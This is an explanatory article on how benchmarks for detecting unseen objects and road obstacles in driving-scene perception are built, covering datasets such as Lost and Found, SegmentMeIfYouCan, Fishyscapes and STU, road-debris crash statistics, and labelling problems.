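# Detecting unseen objects in driving scenes: how the benchmarks are built and what they show about perception under novelty

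## What is an unseen object to a driving system?

An automated vehicle depends on a perception system, which is software that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as where the road, pedestrians and other vehicles are. Its core is a neural network trained on examples labelled from a fixed list of object classes. Mattresses, loose cargo and wild animals also appear on roads, but they are usually missing from the list. An *unseen object* is one that fits none of the listed classes. Researchers have built a series of benchmarks, which are shared test sets with an agreed way of scoring, to test whether perception systems detect such objects.

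### From pixels to class labels

Perception networks work at several levels of detail. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian and labels it. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road or car. The vehicle's path-planning software can use these labels to find which patches of road are free. Most benchmarks for unseen objects build on semantic segmentation.

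The usual training set is Cityscapes, described in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded street video in 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to fall, deliberately avoiding heavy rain and snow. They picked 5,000 images for fine labelling, and annotators traced the outlines of everything in them, which took more than an hour and a half per image, including checks. The labelling scheme had 30 classes, of which they kept 19 for evaluation and dropped the rest as too rare. Eight cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. These 19 are the *known classes* for most of the camera networks in this field.

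Each Cityscapes class has a written definition, and some cover more than the name suggests. A tram counts as a train, a person in a wheelchair counts as a rider, and a van counts as a car or a truck depending on whether its cargo body is separate from the cab. Movable things without their own class, such as luggage, animals, chairs and tables, were labeled *void*, which marks pixels that training and scoring skip. A network trained on Cityscapes may well have processed images with chairs in them, but training never corrected its output on those pixels.

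### Why the network cannot answer "none of these"

For every pixel, the network computes one raw score per known class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities. With $n$ classes and raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The pixel gets the label with the highest probability, and engineers commonly read that probability as the network's confidence.

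A toy network with only three classes (car, person and road) might give a chair's pixels raw scores of 4 for car, 2 for person and 1 for road. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives about 84% for car, 11% for person and 4% for road, so the network labels the chair a car with 84% confidence.

The three probabilities must add up to 100% whatever is in front of the camera, which leaves no room for a fourth answer. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw scores. Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives −6, −8 and −9, and softmax returns the same 84%. Low scores for every class might have been a hint that the object resembles nothing on the list, but softmax discards that information.

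With 19 classes, the nearest equivalent to "none of these" would be an even spread of probability, about 5% per class. Some detectors look for such a spread, but networks don't reliably produce one. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, one of the main benchmarks, that segmentation networks tend to be overconfident even on pixels that show an unseen object.

A network could learn an extra class for "other" only from examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of detection methods, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) warn that detectors trained on stand-in unknown objects may overfit to them and miss obstacles that are truly new.

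### New classes, rare examples, domain shift and unusual events

Engineers often file every difficult situation on the road under "corner cases". The term lumps together problems that call for different remedies.

A dog crossing the street is an unseen object for a network trained on Cityscapes, because none of the 19 classes covers animals. In *CODA*, a dataset of hazardous objects from real drives, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish instances of novel classes, like this dog, from novel instances of common classes, such as a cyclist who looks unlike those in the training images. More varied training data may well teach the network to label the cyclist correctly, but it has no correct label for the dog. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, where they explicitly exclude a car in a novel colour because it is still a car.

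*Domain shift* is a change in how familiar things look, caused by weather, light, place, road surface or camera. In a foggy street every object may still belong to a known class, yet the whole image differs from anything in training. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, express the difference through the distribution of the training data, with $x$ for the image and $y$ for the label:

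- An unseen object has a label with $P(y) \approx 0$. It occupies part of an image that is otherwise ordinary, so the image as a whole still has $P(x) > 0$.
- Under domain shift the image itself has $P(x) \approx 0$, while the labels remain common ones, with $P(y) > 0$.

On this account, whether an object is "unseen" depends on the training set, so it can change. Schmidt and colleagues note that a kind of data is no longer a corner case once engineers add it to the training set. A dog, for example, becomes an ordinary object once the training set contains enough labeled dogs. An unseen object can also appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as a lost crate in fog. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar pixels may then respond to the crate, the fog or both.

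In a crash, or when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, every object in the frame may belong to a known class and have the right label. Schmidt and colleagues describe the pedestrian case as risky but known, made difficult by occlusion and short reaction time and remedied mostly by a change in driving behaviour. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks such scenarios, which only become visible over a sequence of images, as the hardest to detect, followed by odd scenes, single unknown objects, domain shifts and, lastly, faulty pixels.

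Scales of this kind are based on examples that people find difficult, which can be misleading. One earlier scheme counted a traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues object that the existing "Level 3" systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive without constant supervision under set conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

### Anomaly, out-of-distribution, outlier

The literature has no universally accepted definition of an anomaly, as Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge in their survey. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, an *anomaly* is an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. In the survey, the word means a rare or unusual instance within the known distribution, such as an odd-looking truck, which would not be an anomaly in the benchmark. An object from an entirely unknown category is instead *out-of-distribution* (OoD or OOD). The survey nevertheless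 ranks methods on images from the benchmark, so the same stuffed toy on the road is an anomaly under the benchmark's definition and OoD under the survey's.

Papers use terms such as "anomaly" and "outlier" in different ways, so what a dataset's annotators marked is a better guide to its contents than the word in its title. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) observes that deep-learning papers often use anomaly, out-of-distribution, novelty and outlier interchangeably. In classical statistics, an outlier was a suspect observation in the existing data, whereas a novelty appears only after training. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 78 datasets, reports that "anomaly" in image work usually means an unseen class, such as a lion in the driving lane, while in traffic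 video work it often means abnormal behaviour, such as a traffic violation.

### Unseen objects and obstacles

An *obstacle* is anything on the drivable surface that a vehicle must not hit, whether its class is unknown, like a sofa, or known, like a stalled car. Obstacles and unseen objects overlap, but neither category contains the other. A cow in a field beside the road is unseen to a network trained on Cityscapes but is not an obstacle. Huang and colleagues give the reverse case of a fallen tree across the road, which belongs to a known class, vegetation, and is dangerous only because of where it lies.

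Chan and colleagues divide their benchmark into an anomaly track and an obstacle track. In the anomaly track, a detector must find objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes anywhere in the image. In the obstacle track, it must find every region of the road that a vehicle cannot drive over. They added the obstacle track because class boundaries are fuzzy (a rickshaw could be considered a kind of car), which makes "outside all classes" hard to apply consistently, and because a vehicle needs a clear road in any case. However, they chose only obstacles that also count as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A high score on the obstacle track is therefore evidence of how well a detector finds unseen objects on the road, but not strong evidence of how it would treat an object from a known class, such as a motorcycle lying in the lane.

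*DriveOSS* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes location in its definition of an outlier. An object outside the known classes counts as an outlier if it stands on the drivable surface or immediately beside it, while benches, bus shelters and bins on the far sidewalk are labelled "other object". The benchmark also has 19 known classes, but they follow SemanticKITTI, a dataset of LiDAR scans, and are not the same 19 as in Cityscapes.

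A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser pulses. Each scan is a cloud of 3D points that mark where pulses hit a surface, and semantic segmentation gives each point a class label, as it does for each pixel in an image. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) is a LiDAR benchmark that combines scans from a 128-beam sensor with images from eight cameras. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists buckets, chairs and surfboards among the objects that STU's makers placed in the scenes.

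Obstacles can be found in a LiDAR scan without class labels, but deciding whether an obstacle is *unseen* requires a list of known classes. To find objects for CODA, Li and colleagues removed the ground-level points from LiDAR scans and grouped the rest into clusters by their geometry. Each cluster was something solid, but most were buildings, trees and ordinary traffic. To filter these out, they needed a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and a detector for common road users.

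### How much harm road debris does

*The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), from the AAA Foundation, a traffic safety charity, gives the best available estimate of debris-related crashes in the United States. It estimates that 319,724 police-reported crashes from 2018 to 2023 involved debris, resulting in 32,802 injuries and 433 deaths. That is about 72 deaths a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 89. National crash databases do not record debris reliably, so the Foundation's researchers read 901 police reports from Michigan, calculated what share of possible debris crashes actually involved debris, and applied the shares to the national counts.

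NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, gives a far higher official figure. Its *Vehicle Safety* page reports an average of 852 deaths and 18,778 injuries a year from collisions with objects between 2020 and 2024, and links the deaths to objects that were "not properly secured". The agency's campaign press release (NHTSA, 2026) rounds these numbers to 850 and 19,000. Neither source explains how the deaths and injuries were counted.

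The two counts cover overlapping but different years, which cannot explain a gap this large. The AAA Foundation found 1,539 deaths, or about 257 a year, in crashes that might have involved debris. When it read the Michigan reports, it confirmed debris in only about 28% of the fatal and serious crashes. Many of the rest involved wreckage from a crash moments earlier. Even without discounting for this, the Foundation's figure is less than a third of NHTSA's, so NHTSA is presumably counting a much broader set of collisions. The Foundation acknowledges that its death estimate is too low if Michigan is unusual.

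Confusion over these numbers dates back to at least 2012, when GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the federal databases had no category to separate a fallen branch from an unsecured load. The number of crashes looks steadier than the number of deaths. An earlier AAA Foundation study, using a different method, estimated more than 200,000 crashes for 2011 to 2014, also roughly 50,000 a year.

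In the Michigan reports, vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tires, accounted for 29% of the debris crashes, and cargo such as furniture and kayaks accounted for another 19%. Police could not identify the object in 21%. Mattresses or box springs appeared in seven reports, sofas in six and chairs in six. None of these has a class in Cityscapes. A few other items, including a bicycle and fallen branches, do have one, so they are obstacles but not unseen objects. The study excluded live animals, so it leaves out the harm from deer and other wildlife.

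Almost all of these crashes involved human drivers, and the figures measure how often debris causes crashes rather than how well a machine would handle it. Crashes in which the driver had first avoided an object account for 11% of the total but 49% of the deaths. This is relevant to driving systems too, because swerving can be worse than hitting the object, and a detector that raises false alarms would give the system more reasons to swerve.

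Such objects cause damage, but they are rare in recorded driving. Li and colleagues searched one million scenes in ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, and found 1,057 that contained a valid corner case, or about one in a thousand, even counting traffic cones and barriers. At that rate, building a test set of 300 scenes requires about 300,000 recorded ones.

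## How are road scenes with unseen objects obtained for testing?

A useful test scene shows an object that is missing from the network's training data but that a vehicle could plausibly encounter. Ordinary driving yields very few such scenes. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* recorded several hours of driving on public roads and marked the moments when an object appeared, such as a bucket on a highway. Only two of the dataset's 70 sequences with unseen objects came from these drives.

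It is also hard to be sure that an object was absent from the training data, since it may appear among the void pixels. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) argue in *AnoVox* that the training data, rather than a list of classes drawn up by experts, should define what counts as normal. They add that this is infeasible with real recordings, because a large unlabelled collection from a fleet of vehicles would certainly contain some odd objects.

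Road scenes with unseen objects are scarce, so dataset makers put objects on real roads, collect photographs from the web, paste objects into ordinary street images, build scenes in a simulator, or reuse existing recordings. Each method gives up some realism, diversity or control over what the scene contains.

### Putting objects on real roads

*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted mainly to small hazards and lost cargo. The researchers drove a stereo camera, which measures depth with two lenses, past 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings chosen for difficulties such as uneven roads, distant objects and strong changes of light. The 112 video sequences come from the Stuttgart area, typically from housing areas, industrial areas and parking lots, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues,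 2023), a survey of 16 datasets. The camera setup was the same as for Cityscapes, so a network trained on Cityscapes can be tested on new objects without a change of camera setup.

Lost and Found has 37 object types, but its training part shows many of the objects, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, count only nine types in the test part that are truly new. Even these nine include children and bicycles, which belong to Cityscapes classes. Chan and colleagues removed both, along with some faulty labels, which cut the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043 and the object types to seven. The Fishyscapes benchmark also uses a cleaned-up selection from Lost and Found, with 100 public and 275 hidden images.

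For RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues took 222 new photographs and added 105 from earlier work. The resulting 327 test images show 31 object types in eight settings in Germany and Switzerland, and some were taken at night or on dirty or snowy roads. The team excluded another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, from its numerical experiments because of the strong domain shift.

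Putting an object such as a chair in a traffic lane is dangerous, so *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* staged 68 sequences on roads with little and slow traffic, using teams of four. A spotter stood at each end of the road, a third person placed objects only after the spotters signalled that it was safe, and the fourth drove the recording car at no more than 50 km/h. If either spotter reported an approaching vehicle, the team stopped recording and removed the object immediately. When choosing objects, STU first ruled out any that overlapped with the labels of two widely used driving datasets.

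These precautions also limit what the scenes can test. If recording stops whenever another vehicle approaches, the object lies on a nearly empty road, and a detector can score well by flagging anything on the asphalt. In AnoVox, Bogdoll and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for this lack of challenging traffic.

Staging is also time-consuming and limits the choice of real objects, as Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects*. They staged 20 videos in which a vehicle approaches objects such as umbrellas, balls and scooters from 20 metres away, and used 13 types of object in all.

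The newest staged dataset, *DriveOSS*, adds bad weather. It includes both objects that the team placed, such as ladders and shopping carts, and objects it came across by chance. Of its 52 sequences, 33 contain unseen objects, and the team recorded these on different routes from the others so that a network could not rely on familiar backgrounds. The test set has eight sequences in clear weather but only two each at night, under cloud, in rain and in snow, so a detector's results in those four conditions are based on little data.

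### Collecting photographs from the web

Web photographs show places and objects that a research team could not easily stage. For RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues started from an existing web collection, discarded poor images and those without a clear road, and added 68 new ones. The resulting dataset has 100 images from around the world, each of a different scene, and covers 26 object types. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues lists elephants, boat trailers, a tent and a piano among them.

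People tend to photograph and upload striking things, often from close up. Unseen objects fill 13.83% of all pixels in RoadAnomaly21, compared with 0.12% in RoadObstacle21. In individual RoadAnomaly21 images, they fill from 0.5% to 40% of the image and can appear anywhere, even in the sky. The dataset is therefore useful for testing whether a detector can handle many kinds of strange object, but poor for testing whether it would spot a small crate far down the road. Web photographs may also be in the training data of large pretrained models.

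Another problem, which *AD4AD* (2026) raises, is that every image in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contains an unseen object. False alarms elsewhere in an image still count against a detector, but the datasets cannot be used to measure how often it would raise one on a street with nothing unusual in it, which is what a vehicle encounters nearly all the time.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, used the same method for ComsAmy, a larger collection of 468 web images with 48 object types. Nearly half of the images (218) show adverse conditions such as rain, fog, darkness or a sandstorm, and the settings include deserts and polar regions. Under their stricter definition, an object outside the Cityscapes classes counts only if it is in the driving area or could move there, and is large or heavy enough to affect the vehicle in a collision.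 This excludes twigs and roadside billboards. The objects are still mostly large, making up 13.02% of all pixels.

### Pasting objects into street images

Pasting objects into existing street images avoids the need to stage a scene on a quiet road or find a suitable photograph. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes validation images overlaid with objects cut from Pascal VOC, a general image collection with outlined objects. The objects come from twelve classes that Cityscapes lacks: airplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Because the street images already have labels and the cut-outs have outlines, every finished scene is fully labelled without further annotation. Sizes and positions are random, except that mammals are more likely to appear in the lower half of the image and birds and airplanes in the upper half.

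A raw cut-out would stand out through its sharp edges or wrong brightness. For a second dataset, Fishyscapes Web, which uses cut-outs from the web, the team developed a longer series of adjustments:

- The software softens the edge of the object so that it fades into the background.
- It moves the object's brightness towards that of the pixels underneath, and its colours towards those of the street image.
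- It adds motion blur, and a second blur that depends on the position in the image and imitates distance.
- It adds colour noise and a glow like that of an overexposed photograph.

The software has no 3D model of the pasted object, so it cannot relight the object or give it a correct shadow. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. In one Fishyscapes image, they estimated the direction of the light by hand and found that it differed between the object and the street. Existing techniques for identifying doctored photographs are good at finding such inconsistencies. A detector could also use these inconsistencies to score well without responding to anything unfamiliar about the object itself.

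In 2020, Fishyscapes added a check for detectors that react to traces of pasting. In some images of the Web dataset, the software pastes in an ordinary Cityscapes object, such as a car or a person, instead of an unseen one. A detector that relies on those traces will flag the familiar object too, and the false alarm lowers its score. The check is incomplete because the software applies random placement and colour matching only to the unseen objects, so a detector could still learn to flag things in odd places or with shifted colours.

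Newer tools generate the object instead. They use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image that fits a description. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, generate the entire scene in three steps:

1. One model draws a new street from a map of class labels, in whatever weather the text prompt asks for.
2. Another component chooses a box on the drivable area and scales it by its height in the image, so that objects further away come out smaller.
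3. A diffusion model paints an object, such as a sofa or a dog, into the box.

The test set has 1,200 images with 93 object types, six kinds of weather and six settings, including tunnels and gas stations. The images are entirely synthetic, including the road. Liu and colleagues picked them from the same pool of about 10,000 that they offer for training. A detector trained on that pool therefore has an advantage, because it has already learned the generator's style.

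Other researchers digitally add objects to real recordings. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses one reference photograph of an object to insert that object at a chosen 3D position in both a camera image and the matching LiDAR scan.

### Building the scene in a simulator

A simulator renders the object together with the rest of the scene, so light and orientation are consistent. Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards in the open-source driving simulator CARLA for this reason. They generated training images in three virtual towns and validation images in a fourth. They then inserted 250 different object models into two more towns to produce 1,500 test images.

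The scenes are implausible despite the correct lighting. According to their appendix, the objects include whales, pirate ships and a lunar module, and sizes and locations may not match those in the real world. Maag and colleagues point out that most of the objects appear in the background or where no vehicle would drive. A network also has to be trained on simulated streets before it can be tested on these scenes, so the result may not apply to a network trained on real photographs.

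For CARLA-WildLife, Maag and colleagues put the objects on the road, as in their staged videos. The dataset has 26 simulated sequences with 18 object types, including dogs, canoes and traffic cones. The simulator supplies an exact outline of every object and the distance of every pixel, which would take a lot of work to obtain on a real street.

AnoVox, by Bogdoll and colleagues, is the most tightly controlled dataset, with 178 object types and 245,600 frames. They specify what is normal, including the recording car and its sensors, the towns, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and then generate training data to match. This guarantees that no test object appears in the training data. Many frames contain no anomaly, so the dataset can also be used to test for false alarms on ordinary streets.

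When AnoVox placed strange objects on the road in the CARLA simulator, they caused traffic jams, and the recording car often could not reach them. AnoVox therefore turned all the traffic lights on the car's route green and sent other vehicles around the blocked lane. Because these detours are also abnormal driving, the rerouted vehicles carry an extra label that lets testers filter out the resulting false alarms. A person still has to choose the objects, and the largest group in AnoVox, with 67 of the 178 types, consists of "special" items such as Pokémon figures.

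### Reusing recorded datasets

Any known class can serve as an unseen one if it is kept out of the network's training data. For BDD-Anomaly, Hendrycks and colleagues took BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and moved every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train into a new test set. The resulting split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. The scenes are all real and include rain, snow and night. Chan and colleagues argue that three object types offer little diversity, but Hendrycks and colleagues say the dataset still has far more individual objects than Lost and Found.

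Testers can hold some classes of an existing dataset out of training and use them as unseen objects, but the choice of classes is a problem. A standard Cityscapes network is already trained on motorcycles, bicycles and trains, so using these classes means training a new network without them. Some held-out classes also resemble ones that stay in, as a train resembles a bus. Vistas-NP avoids this resemblance by holding out everything associated with humans from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images from many countries. With 11,167 test images, it was the largest dataset in the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues. The test is artificial, though, since nobody would build a driving system without training it to recognise people.

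The alternative is to search existing recordings for objects that were already unusual. CODA did this by filtering LiDAR clusters from the ONCE dataset. For two smaller parts of CODA, with 309 and 134 images, people instead checked objects already labeled with uncommon classes such as "misc". CODA later added 717 more images from ONCE and 4,167 from another dataset, SODA10M.

The objects in CODA are real and nobody placed them, but the search method affects which ones are included. If the filter classifies an unknown object as a car with high confidence, the object is left out unless an annotator adds it by hand, so CODA can miss errors that a benchmark should catch. According to the survey, the objects in most parts of CODA are mainly at the roadside and have little relevance to the vehicle's path. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* adds that some of the objects, such as traffic cones and barriers,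 may also appear in the training images.

In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used the existing labels in Apolloscape, a Chinese dataset of 143,000 video frames, to find traffic cones, road poles, tricycles, groups of tricycles and dustbins. They kept only obstacles whose centre lay on the road, which left 12,480 frames.

### Many images, few objects

The table compares one or two camera datasets for each method. Chan and colleagues compiled most of the figures for the real-world datasets up to 2021. A dash marks a missing figure.

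| Dataset | Method | Test images | Object types | Scenes | Weather and light | Pixels on unseen objects | Private labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staged | 1,203 | 9 | 13 | Clear | 0.12% | No |
| RoadObstacle21 | Staged | 327 | 31 | 8 | Clear, snow, night | 0.12% | Yes |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web | 100 | 26 | 100 | Clear, snow | 13.83% | Yes |
| ComsAmy | Web | 468 | 48 | 7 landscapes | Clear, rain, night, frost, fog, blizzard, sandstorm | 13.02% | – |
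| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 1,000 | 12 | Cityscapes streets | Clear, artificial fog | About 2% | Yes |
| ClimaOoD | Generated | 1,200 | 93 | 6 settings | Clear, cloud, rain, fog, snow, night | 2.37% | – |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | 1,500 | 250 models | 2 virtual towns | Varied | – | No |
| BDD-Anomaly | Classes held out | 810 | 3 | 810 | Clear, rain, snow, night | 0.83% | No |

Lost and Found has twelve times as many test images as RoadAnomaly21 but only about a third as many object types. Chan and colleagues explain that the Lost and Found images are closely spaced video frames. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a detector that misses a crate in one will usually miss it in the next.

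Statisticians describe this loss of information with the effective sample size. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are always the same), then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Lost and Found has 1,203 test images from 13 scenes, or about 93 per scene. If results on images from the same scene had a correlation of 0.5, the test set would provide as much information as about 26 independent images. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation would be lower where a scene contains several different objects. RoadAnomaly21 has one image per scene, so all 100 of its images count as independent.

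The obstacle dataset that Rai and colleagues drew from Apolloscape is the extreme case, with 12,480 frames from only 12 sequences, about 1,000 frames each, and five labels. Sequences this long are useful for testing whether a detector keeps detecting an object from one frame to the next, but much less useful for testing how it would handle a kind of object outside those five labels.

### Private labels and changing test sets

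If a test set is fully public, developers can train a detector to separate its unseen objects from ordinary street images. The detector would then score well without being any better at noticing other unseen objects. This is possible with Lost and Found and BDD-Anomaly, whose labels are public.

Chan and colleagues publish the test images for SegmentMeIfYouCan but keep the labels private. Developers upload their detector's predictions to a server, which scores them and posts the results on a public leaderboard. Developers also get 10 extra labelled images for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21 to check that their software works with the benchmark. STU similarly keeps 51 of its 70 sequences in a closed test set. Because the SegmentMeIfYouCan images are public, anyone can look through the 100 photographs of RoadAnomaly21, see that they include elephants and boat trailers, and choose training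 examples to match.

Fishyscapes also hides most of its test images. Its street backgrounds are public Cityscapes photographs, so a program could in principle find the pasted object by comparing each test image with the original. To prevent this, Fishyscapes adds artificial fog to the street in some of the images. Developers must also declare whether they trained on objects that stood in for unknown ones.

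A hidden but fixed test set still has a limited range of objects, and over time it may favour detectors that happen to handle those objects best. Fishyscapes Web therefore changes regularly. A script uses a changing list of keywords to search the web for recently uploaded cut-outs, and a person only removes unsuitable ones, such as those with watermarks. The Fishyscapes team considered recording new real scenes each time, but labelling them several times a year would have cost too much.

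## Why are unseen objects hard to label?

Annotators have to mark the pixels or LiDAR points in a test scene that belong to unseen objects. Any annotator can recognize a car, but to decide whether an object is *unseen*, they also have to know what was in a particular network's training data, which the image doesn't show.

### The same object under different training sets

Lost and Found has a training part and a test part, and 26 of its obstacle types appear in both. A crate, if it were one of these types, would be unseen for a network trained on Cityscapes but familiar to one trained on Lost and Found's training part. Huang and colleagues argue that the test should treat all 26 types as background for the second network. An alarm on the crate would then be correct for the first network but false for the second.

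Datasets such as BDD-Anomaly hold some classes out of training and label them as unseen, so their labels are correct only for networks trained without those classes. Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on BDD-Anomaly for this reason and because its labels contain errors.

Most dataset makers treat anything outside the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes as an anomaly, a convention that Bogdoll and colleagues call "Cityscapes as normality" in their survey. In the parts of CODA that came from an automatic search, what counted as normal depended on the classes of the filtering networks. Researchers can't simply pool labels made under different conventions into one large test set. Bogdoll and colleagues identify only four datasets that are similar enough to combine: RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21, the Fishyscapes selection from Lost and Found, and the staged videos by Maag and colleagues.

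### Objects that appear in training without a label

Even with Cityscapes as the fixed reference, some objects are neither clearly seen nor clearly unseen. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists 11 of the 30 classes as void, which means every evaluation leaves them out. Eight of these are ordinary categories that annotators outlined, such as trailer, caravan, bridge and guard rail. The other three are catch-all labels. Cordts and colleagues define "static" as covering fixed things without a class of their own, such as mountains, street lights and the backs of traffic signs, along with areas too distant or hidden to identify, and "dynamic" as covering movable things such as animals.

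Training skips void pixels, so a Cityscapes network is trained on images that contain street lights but never learns to label them. Chan and colleagues say that void regions are not strictly anomalies, because they are seen during training. However, *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* reports that current methods are highly sensitive to objects that were present but ignored in training, so a detector may well treat a street light as new.

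Some unlisted objects carry a known label. In Cityscapes, labelled foreground objects must not have holes, so annotators labelled everything visible through a car window as "car", which would include a dog on the back seat.

The table shows the outcome of each case. The first six rows apply to a Cityscapes network tested on RoadAnomaly21. The last row applies to a network trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on STU.

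| Object | Label in training | Label in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Van with a single body | Car | Not anomaly |
| Rickshaw | None defined | Anomaly |
| Boat trailer | Trailer, treated as void | Anomaly |
| Cow | Void | Anomaly |
| Street light | Void | Void |
| Mountain | Void | Void |
| Parking meter | Ignored | Unlabeled |

An annotator can label the van by reading the Cityscapes definitions, but no definition settles how to label the rickshaw. Chan and colleagues give it as an example of a fuzzy class boundary, yet they include rickshaws among their anomalous vehicles. If a network labels a rickshaw as a car with high confidence, a detector that relies on this confidence will miss it, even though "car" is arguably a reasonable label. The detectors designed for anomaly segmentation did worse on anomalous vehicles, which also include jet skis and carriages, than on the other categories.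 The fuzzy boundary, rather than poor detection, may explain part of that gap.

The cow and the street light have the same status in training but different labels in the test. Chan and colleagues reserve void for objects that are not of main interest in a street scene, and a cow on the road is of more interest than a street light beside it. This choice is sensible but cannot be derived from the training data. It also conflicts with a stricter definition elsewhere in their paper, that an anomaly is an object that cannot be seen in the Cityscapes data at all. Animals can be seen there, since the written definition of "dynamic" gives them as an example.

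### SegmentMeIfYouCan's three labels

For RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues gave every pixel one of three labels:

- *Not anomaly* is for anything that fits the written definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
- *Anomaly* is for regions that annotators cannot clearly assign to any of those classes.
- *Void* is for things of little interest in a street scene, such as mountains or water in the background, and for ambiguous cases. Some cases are ambiguous because the whole scene looks very different from Cityscapes.

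The "anomaly" and "void" labels overlap. A distant shape that could be a shed or a parked caravan might be labelled "anomaly" because it is hard to assign to a class, or "void" because it is ambiguous. The policy leaves the choice to the annotator.

RoadObstacle21 uses simpler rules. The whole drivable area, including patches that look different from the rest of the road, is "not obstacle". Any object that the drivable area visually encloses is an "obstacle", and everything outside the road is void.

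At least three people reviewed every labelled image in both datasets. This was manageable with 100 and 327 test images, but would take far more work with thousands. Chan and colleagues still warn in the dataset's documentation that the annotations can contain errors because people made them.

The *OoDIS* benchmark (2024) reuses these datasets to test whether detectors can separate individual objects. It also ignores regions for which no class can be defined, such as advertisement posts and areas too dark to identify in Cityscapes. Leaving out dark areas is fair, since people could not label them either. But an unlit object at night is a hazard, and a test that omits it will make detection look easier than it is.

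The outlines are another source of error, especially for small objects. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 18 pixels. If it were a 3-by-6-pixel rectangle and the annotator drew each side one pixel too far out, the label would cover 40 pixels (5 by 8), more than twice the true area. The largest object in RoadAnomaly21 covers 883,319 pixels, and the same error would change its area by well under 1% if its shape were compact.

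### Labelling LiDAR scans for STU

A LiDAR scan is harder to label than a photograph because a distant object may consist of only a few points. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* describes a process with several rounds:

1. A network trained on SemanticKITTI produced a first set of labels.
2. Annotators corrected these labels, using "inlier" for all known classes together, "outlier" for unseen objects and "unlabeled" for questionable points. Their instructions were to label inliers and outliers with great care and to leave larger areas unlabeled where they had difficulty.
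3. They refined the result and checked each other's work.
4. They looked at the predictions of the baselines, which are the detectors that STU tests for comparison, to find known objects they had missed.

Three annotators each worked eight hours a week for several months. Labelling a scene took about four hours and refining it another two. If only one annotator worked on each of the 70 sequences with unseen objects, the work took about 420 hours, or 17 to 18 weeks for the three of them.

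In STU, the annotators marked parking meters, utility boxes and lamps as "unlabeled" because these objects had appeared in the network's training data but the network had not learned a class for them. The annotators labelled everything the sensor could detect, including unseen objects up to 150 metres away, but STU scores only the first 50 metres because the SemanticKITTI training labels end there.

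The check against the baselines could bias the test in their favour. Suppose a baseline flags a utility box. The annotators notice the alarm and set the box to "unlabeled", so the alarm no longer counts against the baseline. A later detector might flag a different ambiguous object that no baseline flagged. The annotators would have had no reason to recheck that object, so the new detector would be penalised for a similar false alarm.

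The bias is probably small. STU's makers placed nearly all of the unseen objects themselves and knew where they were, so the check can have had little influence on which objects the test contains. If the annotators also set every utility box to "unlabeled", whether or not a baseline had flagged it, most of the advantage would disappear. The remaining bias would affect false alarms more than missed objects. Researchers could measure it by re-examining a random sample of regions that no baseline flagged and counting the labelling errors.

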